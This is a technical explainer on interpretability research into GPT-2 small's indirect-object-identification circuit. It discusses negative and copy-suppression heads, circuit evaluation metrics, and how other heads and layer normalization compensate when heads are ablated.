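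In this additive account, a head's contribution stays the same whatever else researchers remove, so the gain from removing two negative heads should equal the sum of their separate gains. In a real transformer, later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so removing a head can change what later components contribute. For example, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they ablated any single MLP other than the first, but the logit difference dropped to −1.1 when they ablated all eleven after the first.

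### What happens when the negative heads go

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the two negative heads inside their circuit, with every head outside it already mean-ablated.

| Negative heads removed from the circuit | Average logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 or 2.62 |
| 11.10 | 3.13 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 |
| 10.7 and 11.10 | 4.07 |
| For comparison: the full model | 3.56 |

The first row has two values because Wang and colleagues' figures for the whole circuit disagree. Their main text puts the circuit 0.46 below the full model, at 3.10. Their results table, which is the source of the other circuit scores here, gives 2.62. The gap is too large to be a rounding difference.

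The gain from removing each head alone depends heavily on the starting point. Starting from 3.10, removing head 11.10 adds 0.03 and removing head 10.7 adds 0.17. Starting from 2.62, the gains are 0.51 and 0.65. Either way, removing both heads together adds more than the sum of the separate gains, 0.97 against 0.20 in the first case and 1.45 against 1.16 in the second.

Other comparisons avoid the problem. Removing head 10.7 adds 0.94 to the score when 11.10 is already gone, and removing 11.10 adds 0.80 when 10.7 is already gone. The circuit scores higher than the full model only when both heads are removed.

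The lower starting point seems more plausible for this comparison. If the circuit scored 3.10, head 11.10 would have lowered its score by only 0.03 while 10.7 was present. But path patching had shown a large negative effect for 11.10, and no later head could have hidden it, because 11.10 is in the last layer. This argument isn't conclusive, since path patching measured the effect in the full model, not in the circuit.

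The shortfall is likely because 11.10 reads what 10.7 wrote. Without 10.7, the stream favors "Mary" more strongly by layer 11, and 11.10 may write against "Mary" more strongly as a result, which would cancel part of the gain from removing 10.7. If we start from the lower figure, 11.10 lowers the circuit's score by 0.51 when 10.7 is present and by 0.80 when it has been removed.

Ablating everything outside the published circuit, which includes both negative heads, lowered the score to 87% of the full model's, according to the main text. (The exact share depends on how researchers compute it, as *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* explains.) The score rose above 3.56, to 4.07, only when Wang and colleagues also removed the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, leaving 24 heads. The 4.07 therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 small does the task better when researchers ablate only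 what is outside the circuit.

### How much the negative heads cost the full model

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) later removed the same two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, from GPT-2 small and left all the others in place. The experiment used 128 pairs of names in four sentence frames, each with the names in both orders. Mean ablation, which replaced each head's output with its average on prompts from the same template, raised the logit difference by 2.27 on average. Zero ablation raised it by 2.34.

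The gain is much larger than in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but the two experiments used different sentences and reference prompts, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The results of mean and zero ablation agree, which suggests that the gain comes mostly from removing the part of the heads' output that varies with the prompt.

Erramilli also tested whether the negative heads' effect depends on the Name Movers. Mean-ablating the three Name Movers alone lowered the logit difference by 0.30. If the effects were additive, ablating all five heads would have raised it by 2.27 − 0.30 = 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14. With the Name Movers already ablated, removing the negative heads therefore raised the logit difference by about 0.44, a fifth of the increase in the intact model.

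Zero ablation gave the same pattern, with a joint gain of 0.77 compared with 0.14 under mean ablation. The joint gain fell short of the additive prediction by 1.83 under mean ablation and 1.68 under zero ablation, so the shortfall does not depend much on the replacement value.

Erramilli's explanation is that the negative heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads have already begun to copy, so they lower "Mary" less when the Name Movers no longer raise it. Wang and colleagues had seen signs of this. After they ablated the Name Movers, the direct effects of the negative heads became less harmful, and that of head 10.7 became positive.

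Such opposition may be common in the circuit. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it, and measured how later heads responded. Seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach responded roughly in proportion, and all seven supported the answer less as the signal grew stronger.

The additive account therefore correctly predicts that removing 10.7 and 11.10, which make negative contributions, raises the score, but it does not predict the size of the gain well. These heads lower the score by 2.27 when the Name Movers are working, and that amount can change under other conditions.

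A gain from ablating a head also does not show that the head is a Negative Name Mover. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined language models during a stage of training when they scored the repeated name higher than the right one. Mean-ablating selected copying heads improved the logit difference in all four models tested, by 0.18 to 0.80. Presumably these heads were copying the repeated name before the models had learned to suppress it. The heads were harmful only during that stage.

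### Testing whether the circuit is right

Wang and colleagues kept the negative heads in the circuit because they wanted it to explain the model's behavior, including the parts that make the model worse at the task. They could have reported a higher score without these heads. They assessed the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

$F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model. A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, but this is not a demanding test by itself. A simpler "naive" circuit has 13 heads: the Name Movers, the S-Inhibition Heads, the Previous Token Heads, two Induction Heads and two Duplicate Token Heads. It has no negative or backup heads, yet its score came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's score.

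The close match is probably due in part to cancellation. Without its negative heads, the 26-head circuit scores 4.07, which is too high. The naive circuit also omits 11 heads that mostly help, which brings its score back down. Removing one of these, Induction Head 5.9, from the circuit without negative heads lowers the score from 4.07 to 3.33. A circuit that omits heads with opposite effects can therefore match the model's score without reproducing how the model arrives at it.

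Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when researchers remove the same heads from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $K$ contains the three Name Movers, for instance, the naive circuit has nothing left to copy the name, while the full model still has its backup heads. The naive circuit therefore fails, although it passed the test of faithfulness.

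A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and on these the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model. They then searched for bad cases by building up $K$ one head at a time, choosing heads that made the discrepancy larger. This search found discrepancies of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's score. (That it equals the circuit's faithfulness percentage is a coincidence.)

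The circuit is incomplete. When certain heads are removed, the rest of the circuit no longer predicts what the model does, so something outside the circuit must account for the difference. The subsets of heads that caused this failure mixed several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them. Three of the four subsets they list include head 10.7. In this harder search, the naive circuit and the 26-head circuit failed by similarly large amounts, so the larger circuit is clearly better only in the milder tests.

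Minimality asks whether every head in the circuit matters. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is necessary because heads can be redundant. Removing one S-Inhibition Head may do little while the other three remain, but removing all four lowers the circuit's score to 0.24. The score falls to 0.60 without the Duplicate Token Heads, to 0.97 without the Induction Heads and to 1.31 without the Previous Token Heads. Every head passed the test, but some passed only narrowly. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the score changed from 0.45 to 0.41, a difference of about 1% of the full model's score.

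The formula takes the absolute value of the change, so a head passes whether its removal lowers or raises the score. The two negative heads pass because, once one is gone, removing the other raises the score by 0.80 or 0.94, depending on which is removed first. Name Mover 9.6 also passes because of a rise, since removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 took the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11.

In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván object that Wang and colleagues' definition allows a circuit to count as minimal even when removing a head would greatly improve it. They imagine a model in which one node does the task perfectly, a second always adds 1 to the output, and a third always subtracts 1. The second and third cancel out, so the model works. A circuit containing only the first and third nodes scores 0, and removing the third raises the score to 1. The definition still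 counts the third node as necessary, because removing it makes a large difference.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the circuit is for. Harmful heads shouldn't count as necessary if the aim is to find the smallest set of heads that does the task. But heads 10.7 and 11.10 clearly belong in the circuit if it is meant to explain the full model's score.

Niels and Iván's other objections are harder to answer. Minimality checks heads one at a time, so it can miss a group that researchers could remove together without any loss. In their example, all three nodes pass, although the first alone does as well as all three. Completeness has a related problem. Since $K$ can be the empty set, a circuit must be faithful to be complete. In the example, the circuit made of the first and third nodes is incomplete, and removing the third makes it complete. A poor completeness score can therefore mean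 that a circuit is missing something useful, or that it contains a harmful part without the part that offsets it.

### A larger margin, not more right answers

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of removing the negative heads only by the average logit difference, which rose from 3.56 to 4.07. This means the typical ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's rose from about 35 to about 59. Accuracy was already 99.3%, so almost all of this increase is added confidence in right answers. The averages don't show whether any wrong answers changed.

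*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on IOI. This need not contradict the 99.3% figure, which comes from comparing only the two names. An ablation's effect on accuracy is meaningful only if the baseline uses the same prompts and the same definition of a right answer.

Testing whether the negative heads cause GPT-2 small to choose the wrong name would require sentences on which it makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues built some by repeating the right name too, in an extra sentence about Mary's day just before John gives her the milk. Both names then occur twice, so the circuit can no longer distinguish them by finding the repeated name. The average logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit in 23.4% of sentences. When the extra sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the error rate was only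 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the errors.

Removing the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 would not necessarily correct these errors. If the Name Movers wrongly copy "John" in a particular sentence, the negative heads may be lowering the score of "John", and ablating them could make the mistake worse.

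## What negative heads do on ordinary text

GPT-2 small was trained to predict web text, yet two of its heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the right name's score in the IOI task. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model avoid a high loss when it is wrong. The training loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model raises its top prediction from 98% to 99%, halving the probability of every other token. The loss falls by 0.01 if the prediction is right and rises by 0.69 if it is wrong. The extra confidence reduces the average loss only if the model is right at least 98.6% of the time, so a head that limits confidence could also reduce it.

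Hedging could explain why a negative head exists, but not which tokens it makes less likely or how it finds them.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, answered that question for head 10.7 by studying it on ordinary text. They define a negative head as one that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens. Head 10.7 mostly does this to words that the model is about to repeat, in three steps:

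1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head's query at "and" reflects this prediction and matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

Other components already support "war", the right completion, and the head raises its probability only by lowering a competitor's. Web text has many similar cases. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the probability of a second "Adobe", and the next word is "passwords". After "stopped cocaine and", it does the same to a second "cocaine", and the next word is "alcohol".

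To check how typical these cases are, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head's effect on the output across OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, all three steps had occurred. That is, a word from the context was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head, the head attended to that word more than to all or all but one of the others, and the word was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. (They read the model's prediction partway through by multiplying the residual stream at that point by the unembedding matrix, a technique called the logit lens.)

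### What the three percentages measure

The best-known figures for head 10.7 are 84.70% and 95.72%, which come from the head's weights, and 76.9%, which comes from running the model on text.

For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues computed how the head would change all the logits if it attended only to that token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head would lower most. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most lowered in 78.24% of cases. The head often lowered a closely related token's logit even more, such as that of "prison" when it attended to "prisons". The tokens it doesn't suppress are mostly function words like "of" and "the". An earlier "the" gives little reason to expect another, so there may be little copying to suppress.

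The 95.72% figure describes where the head attends. The researchers used a single token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a residual stream that predicts only that token, and measured how well it matched every token in the vocabulary as a key. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token the model had just read instead of one it was predicting. This suggests that the head was not simply matching similar vectors, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The test is idealized, since a real residual stream contains far more than one prediction. McDougall and colleagues also found that the predicted token's direction accounts for only part of the head's attention.

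For the 76.9%, they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of context words that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output only the part that lowers the same word's logit. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals, using the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. With $D_{\text{CS}}$ for the average distance when only copy suppression remains and $D_{\text{mean}}$ for the distance when they mean-ablated the head's direct effect entirely, the share explained is

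$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{CS}}}{D_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%$$

The 76.9% is a share of the head's total effect on the predictions, not how often the head suppresses copying. For comparison, the same procedure preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although none scored as high as head 10.7. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% if increases and decreases in the loss count separately instead of canceling. The mechanism therefore explains the head's average benefit better than its effect on individual words.

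### A small benefit on average

Ablating the head's direct effect raised the model's loss on OpenWebText by 0.0102, from about 3.03, which lowered the probability of the actual next token by about 1% on average. Ablating only the head's effects through later components raised the loss by 0.0016.

The average combines much larger helpful and harmful effects. McDougall and colleagues found almost as many predictions that the head makes worse as predictions that it improves. Most heads in GPT-2 small's last three layers, not only negative heads, have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. Two heads, 8.10 and 9.5, are harmful on most predictions but helpful on average.

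A head like this looks harmful on any task where copying is always right. Suppose earlier layers give a word from the context a probability of 60%, and the head lowers its logit by 1. The word's probability falls to about 36%, and every other token becomes more likely. The loss rises by 0.52 if the next word is the copied one and falls by 0.48 if it is something else.

| How often the copied word is right | Average change in loss from suppression |
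|---|---|
| 40% of the time | −0.08 |
| 48% of the time | about 0 |
| Always | +0.52 |

On text where the copied word is wrong, training would favor a head that suppresses copying. In the IOI task, the right answer is always a name from earlier in the sentence, and the Name Movers nearly always copy the correct one. The head therefore lowers the right answer's logit on almost every prompt. A researcher who saw only these prompts would wrongly conclude that the head's function is to suppress the right answer.

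Anti-induction heads support this interpretation. Olsson and colleagues noticed them in 2022 while studying induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After seeing A B, an induction head predicts B when A appears again, while an anti-induction head makes B less likely. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on two tasks, repeated random tokens and IOI. Among heads that lowered the right answer on both, the two scores correlated strongly, and they reported in the paper's 2023 preprint that GPT-2 small's head 10.7 ranked first on each. Random tokens contain no names or grammar, so the similarity between the tasks is that copying gives the right answer. However, some heads lowered the right answer on only one task, so the correspondence isn't complete.

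### Suppressing falsehoods, or suppressing copying?

The same two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, help on tasks where copying is always wrong. Ortu and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". These two heads did the most to favor the fact over the false word in the prompt. They concluded that such heads suppress false statements.

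Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this against the simpler explanation that the heads suppress copying in general. They first repeated the original experiment, multiplying the two heads' attention to the false word by a constant, and counted the true answers across 10,000 prompts.

| Attention to the false word multiplied by | True answers out of 10,000 |
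|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (the unmodified model) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

Here, switching off the heads' attention to the copied word reduces accuracy, whereas ablating the heads on IOI raises the right name's score. (At 100, the model's output breaks down and it gives neither answer.)

They then replaced the false statement with the true one, so that the prompt gave the right answer and asked for it again. Strengthening the heads lowered GPT-2 small's accuracy to below 90% at a multiplier of 5 and below 70% at 10. This suggests that the heads don't suppress only falsehoods, because strengthening them should then have made little difference. The accuracy of Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model with its own set of fact-favoring heads, also fell below 70% at 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

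A second result suggests that the heads don't retrieve facts either. In 62% of GPT-2 small's prompts, the subject contained the right answer, as "Toyota Corolla" would in a question about who makes the car. At a multiplier of 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts. On the other prompts, it gave the true answer only 23% of the time and neither the true nor the false word 45% of the time. When the false word becomes less likely, the model gives its next candidate, whether or not that candidate is true.

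I find the case for general copy suppression in GPT-2 small convincing, but multiplying attention by 5 or 10 pushes a head far outside its normal range. The experiment therefore tells us more about what the head does to a true statement when its attention is amplified than about how strongly it does so at normal levels. In Pythia-6.9B, the heads' effects also varied by subject. Head 24.5 favored the copied word when the answer was a place and the fact when it was a language, a difference hidden by its average over all prompts, which was close to zero.

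### Why training produces such heads

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why negative heads form. The first, the hedging hypothesis, is that they reduce overconfidence. The second is that they correct crude copying by earlier layers. Most words become more likely once they have appeared, so early heads learn to repeat them, and a later head learns to undo the excess. The third is that they offset a bias toward immediately repeating the current token, which arises when a model uses one matrix to both embed and unembed tokens. This third theory can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia models use separate matrices and also have copy-suppressing heads, though weaker ones.

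The evidence that negative heads hedge the model's predictions is mixed. Head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small's predictions more spread out, while most heads make them more concentrated. McDougall and colleagues also report that the head reduces a measure of overconfidence. But they write that removing its direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident, the opposite of what should happen if the head lowers confidence. Better calibration could also be a by-product, because lowering the score of a token that the model strongly favors usually flattens its predictions.

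To test the second theory, they suggested checking whether negative heads form alongside copying during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026) provides evidence of this kind from Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. During the early stage when these models preferred the repeated name, the copying heads were already active, but the head that would later suppress that name most was not. The smallest model's accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, while its loss on general text kept improving.

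| Stage of training (160M model) | Suppressing head's attention to the repeated name | Its direct effect on that name's score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| Step 3,000 | 85% | −1.34 |
| End of training | 93% | −6.22 |

The researchers then copied the mature head's weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The 160M model's logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the total improvement by the end of training. The share was 68% in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. So learning to suppress was a large part of the recovery, but not all of it.

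Copying developed before suppression, as the second theory predicts. This doesn't prove that copying causes suppression to develop, because the training data could produce the same order. To test this, researchers would have to alter how copying develops and see whether suppression changes too. The detailed account covers only these three small models, although two GPT-2 training runs showed the same order.

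Whether a suppressing head forms can depend on details of the training data. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) varied the data for a much simpler model, a one-layer, two-head transformer trained to sort lists of ten numbers. When the numbers in a list were typically far apart, each head learned to copy a different range of numbers. When they were closer together, one head copied all numbers and the other suppressed them. For similar average gaps, low variation in the gaps left one head nearly inactive, moderate variation led one head to suppress numbers, and high variation led the heads to copy different ranges.

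Mean-ablating the suppressing head left the sorting model's accuracy unchanged and slightly raised its loss. It also made the model's predictions less confident, so the head had been increasing confidence rather than hedging. A head that subtracts from several candidates can do this if it lowers the runner-up more than the leader. Urdshals and Urdshals propose that suppression adjusts copying by lowering confidence where a model is often wrong and raising it where the model is nearly always right.

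The sorting model is weak evidence about GPT-2 because its two heads are in the same layer. The suppressing head can't read the copying head's output, so it can't respond to a prediction as head 10.7 does. Still, the model is a counterexample to the claim that a head that writes against copied tokens must be there to hedge.

### Negative heads that help with the task

The suppressing heads in *Copying Before Suppression* help with IOI because they suppress the wrong name. Mean-ablating the mature head reduced the logit difference by 2.66 in the 160M model, 1.76 in the 410M and 1.59 in the 1B. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, also found that copy-suppressing heads help in Pythia's IOI circuits. They suggest that earlier layers strongly predict both names and that the heads suppress whichever has occurred more often. In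 GPT-2 small, the S-Inhibition Heads have already directed the Name Movers to the right name, so the suppressing heads lower that name instead.

GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, also has a helpful negative head. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports that head 19.1 attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. Path patching identified it as the most important head for the logit difference.

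They then tested whether the IOI circuit also works on a task with no names. The prompt starts with one solved example to show the format. The model then reads that a table holds, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the color of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colors, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also among the most important for IOI.

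The missing heads explain many of the errors. The inhibition heads, which on IOI steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, spread their attention over all the colors and gave no useful signal. Negative head 19.1 was nearly inactive, with most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and typically less than 5% on the colors.

Merullo and colleagues made these heads behave as they do on IOI. At the position where the model answers, they forced three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colors.

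| Heads redirected to the wrong colors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new errors. Head 19.1 lowered whatever it attended to. The inhibition heads worked at least partly through the copying heads, which attended less to the wrong colors and contributed roughly three times as much to the right answer. Inhibition head 12.3 also writes directly against the words it attends to, so some of its effect may not depend on the copying heads.

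Accuracy rose in this experiment because a negative head did more, not because a head was removed, so the result doesn't support the idea that ablating negative heads improves performance. The method also can't be used to make the model more accurate in practice, since the researchers had to know which colors were wrong before they could direct the heads to them. The experiment does show that a head that makes the model less likely to predict the tokens it attends to can be harmful, inactive or very useful, depending on where it attends.

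### Larger models

The evidence is weaker in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads on ordinary text in Meta's Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but the heads' effects were much smaller than in GPT-2 small. On IOI, the heads' direct contributions were smaller still, and the researchers could no longer distinguish separate groups of positive and negative heads. They suggest that larger models spread the work over more heads and may solve IOI differently.

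*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline within one family of models. In Pythia-410M, copy-suppressing heads lower the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's by about 1.1, or 25% of the model's logit difference. In Pythia-12B they lower it by 0.2, or 5%. The figure for GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, is 0.41, or 9%.

These numbers seem to conflict with the finding that suppression helps Pythia on IOI, including at 410 million parameters, but the studies selected heads differently. Gupta and colleagues looked for heads with the same weight patterns as GPT-2 small's head 10.7, while *Copying Before Suppression* chose the head whose ablation hurt task performance most, a method that could only find a helpful head. A model may well contain both kinds, but nobody has yet compared the two sets of heads directly.

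Gupta and colleagues also offer an explanation for the decline. In the four smaller Pythia models, the logit difference rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls, as though later layers were correcting an excessive preference for the right name. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it is highest at the output, so later heads have less to correct. During training, suppression broadly grows and shrinks with this overshoot. That fits the theory that negative heads form to correct excessive copying, but the evidence is correlational because the researchers observed the overshoot without manipulating it.

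These experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading current models have. Those larger models may have negative heads too, but the trend up to 13 billion parameters gives little reason to expect one or two of them to matter as much as heads 10.7 and 11.10 do in GPT-2 small.

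## How other heads compensate when a head is removed

The measured effect of an ablation is the loss of the head's direct effect plus any change in what later heads and MLPs contribute. Write $c_h$ for the ablated head's direct contribution to the score and $c_k$ for the contribution of a later component. Then

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Delta c_h + \sum_{k} \Delta c_k + \Delta_{\text{norm}}$$

where the last term covers any change in the final rescaling of the stream. The left side is the ablation's total effect. When the other terms on the right offset part of the first, researchers call this self-repair. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. (Later MLPs count as responding components here, whereas path patching includes their reaction in the direct effect.)

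### The Name Movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues found the first known case of this compensation while checking for heads they had missed. They ablated all three of GPT-2 small's Name Movers at once, which should have removed the main source of the correct name, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated path patching on the ablated model to see which heads wrote the answer. Several heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues selected the eight strongest that had no other role in the circuit and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. On the intact model, four of the eight had behaved much like Name Movers, two had attended equally to both names and copied both, and two had attended mainly to the subject's name. After the ablation, the negative heads also became less harmful, and one of them, head 10.7, helped.

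Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise mattered, they removed the Name Movers again but held the backup heads at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

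That is only about half of the 1.11 that the backup heads had added. Other components presumably made up some of the difference, as the backup heads had done for the Name Movers.

The backup heads respond more to the loss of the Name Movers than to the loss of similar heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. After removing the Name Movers or a matched set, they ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance had grown. This ranking identified the documented backup heads with a score of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the Name Movers were removed, but only 0.40 when the matched sets were removed.

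### Less to suppress, and more to copy

Copy suppression explains the negative heads' response. Ablating the Name Movers weakens the prediction of "Mary" that the negative heads respond to, so the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and subtract less from its logit. This offsets part of the drop caused by the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate this with two hypothetical components. The first adds $x$ to a logit, and the second responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the first removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, even though the first component's direct effect was $x$.

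To check that the negative heads depend on the Name Movers in this way, McDougall and colleagues replaced the Name Movers' signal in the negative heads' input with one from a sentence about unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a gap in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. After the Name Movers were ablated, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the summed changes in all the later heads' contributions.

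Weaker suppression of "Mary" can raise a negative head's contribution to zero at most. To help, head 10.7 must do something more, such as lowering "John" by more than "Mary". Wang and colleagues did not determine the cause.

Most of the remaining repair comes from backup heads, which respond in the opposite way. McDougall and colleagues examined the heads' weights for 141 names and found that backup heads attend less to a name when a Name Mover has copied it. Without the Name Movers, they attend to "Mary" more and copy it. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the part of the Name Movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", most backup heads barely changed. These heads must respond to another part of that output, which nobody has yet identified.

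### Whole layers and single heads

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused backup heads to form. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Models can therefore develop backups without dropout, though it may still encourage them.

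McGrath and colleagues used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" to compare two measures of each layer's importance to the model's top prediction. The first was the layer's direct effect on the predicted token's logit. The second was how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt, averaged over 15 such prompts. The second should usually be at least as large as the first, because ablating a layer removes its direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. In most layers it was smaller, and the two measures were only weakly correlated except in late layers.

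Individual examples showed where the difference came from. On one prompt, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made the attention heads of layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLPs lowered the top token's logit less than before. So the two responses in GPT-2 small, more copying and less suppression, also occurred here, though on average the compensation was only partial.

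Rushing and Nanda tested whether models also compensate when a single head is removed rather than a whole layer. They resample-ablated heads in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers.

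Self-repair for the same head varied widely between tokens, which averages don't show. It could be almost zero on one token and exceed the head's whole direct effect on another, in which case ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They were fairly optimistic about circuit searches, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and would still stand out after partial repair. Heads of moderate importance are easier to misclassify.

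Individual MLP neurons did some of the repair. In Llama-7B, after one late head was ablated, the most responsive neuron in the last layer compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Often such neurons had suppressed the prediction before the ablation and suppressed it less afterward. The neurons involved differed from text to text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

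### Layer normalization

Some self-repair involves no later head or neuron at all. It comes from the final rescaling, called layer normalization, which divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Let this number be $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it. If nothing else changes, Rushing and Nanda show that the effect on a logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta c_h$$

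Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 above the average logit and the ablated head contributed 0.5 of that. If the stream becomes 2% shorter, so that $S/S'$ is about 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.04, the logit rises by 0.08, even though the head's own contribution was positive.

In practice, the stream usually gets shorter. Among the tokens where a last-layer head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 90.7% with resample ablation, 98.8% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalization offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30% figure as a rough indication, because they had to cap extreme values to get a meaningful average.

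The logit difference is much less sensitive to this effect than a single logit is, because the first term of the formula multiplies a score of about 3.5 instead of 15. With a ratio of 1.02, removing a contribution of 0.5 lowers the logit difference by 0.44. The logit difference would rise only if the ratio exceeded about 1.17, which is more plausible when researchers ablate many heads at once than when they ablate one.

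Later measurements on IOI fit this. When Gupta and colleagues zero-ablated progressively more of the heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, the change in normalization never added more than 0.21 to the logit difference. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when Gong and colleagues held the normalization fixed.

### Backup or standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposing component was already active before ablation, and that ablation only lifts its opposition. The word "repair" suggests instead that a component detects a loss and switches on. Deleting a signal gives one measurement, which can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response, so they varied the signal in steps.

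In their main task, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether a statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers weakened and then reversed these neurons' signal, and measured the contributions of 81 later directions in the models, such as single neurons, whose weights linked them to words about truth or falsity. The contributions of 68 directions changed roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 against it and 16 with it. One neuron in Gemma went from lowering the correct answer's score by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. Changes in normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

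The IOI results are compatible with this account. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and Gong and colleagues found that this contribution grew gradually as they removed more Name Movers. But even with a gradual response, some heads may still be true backups that do the job when others don't. Rushing and Nanda observed GPT-2 small's backup heads copying names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. They also gave these heads the input that the Name Movers normally receive, and the heads began to copy.

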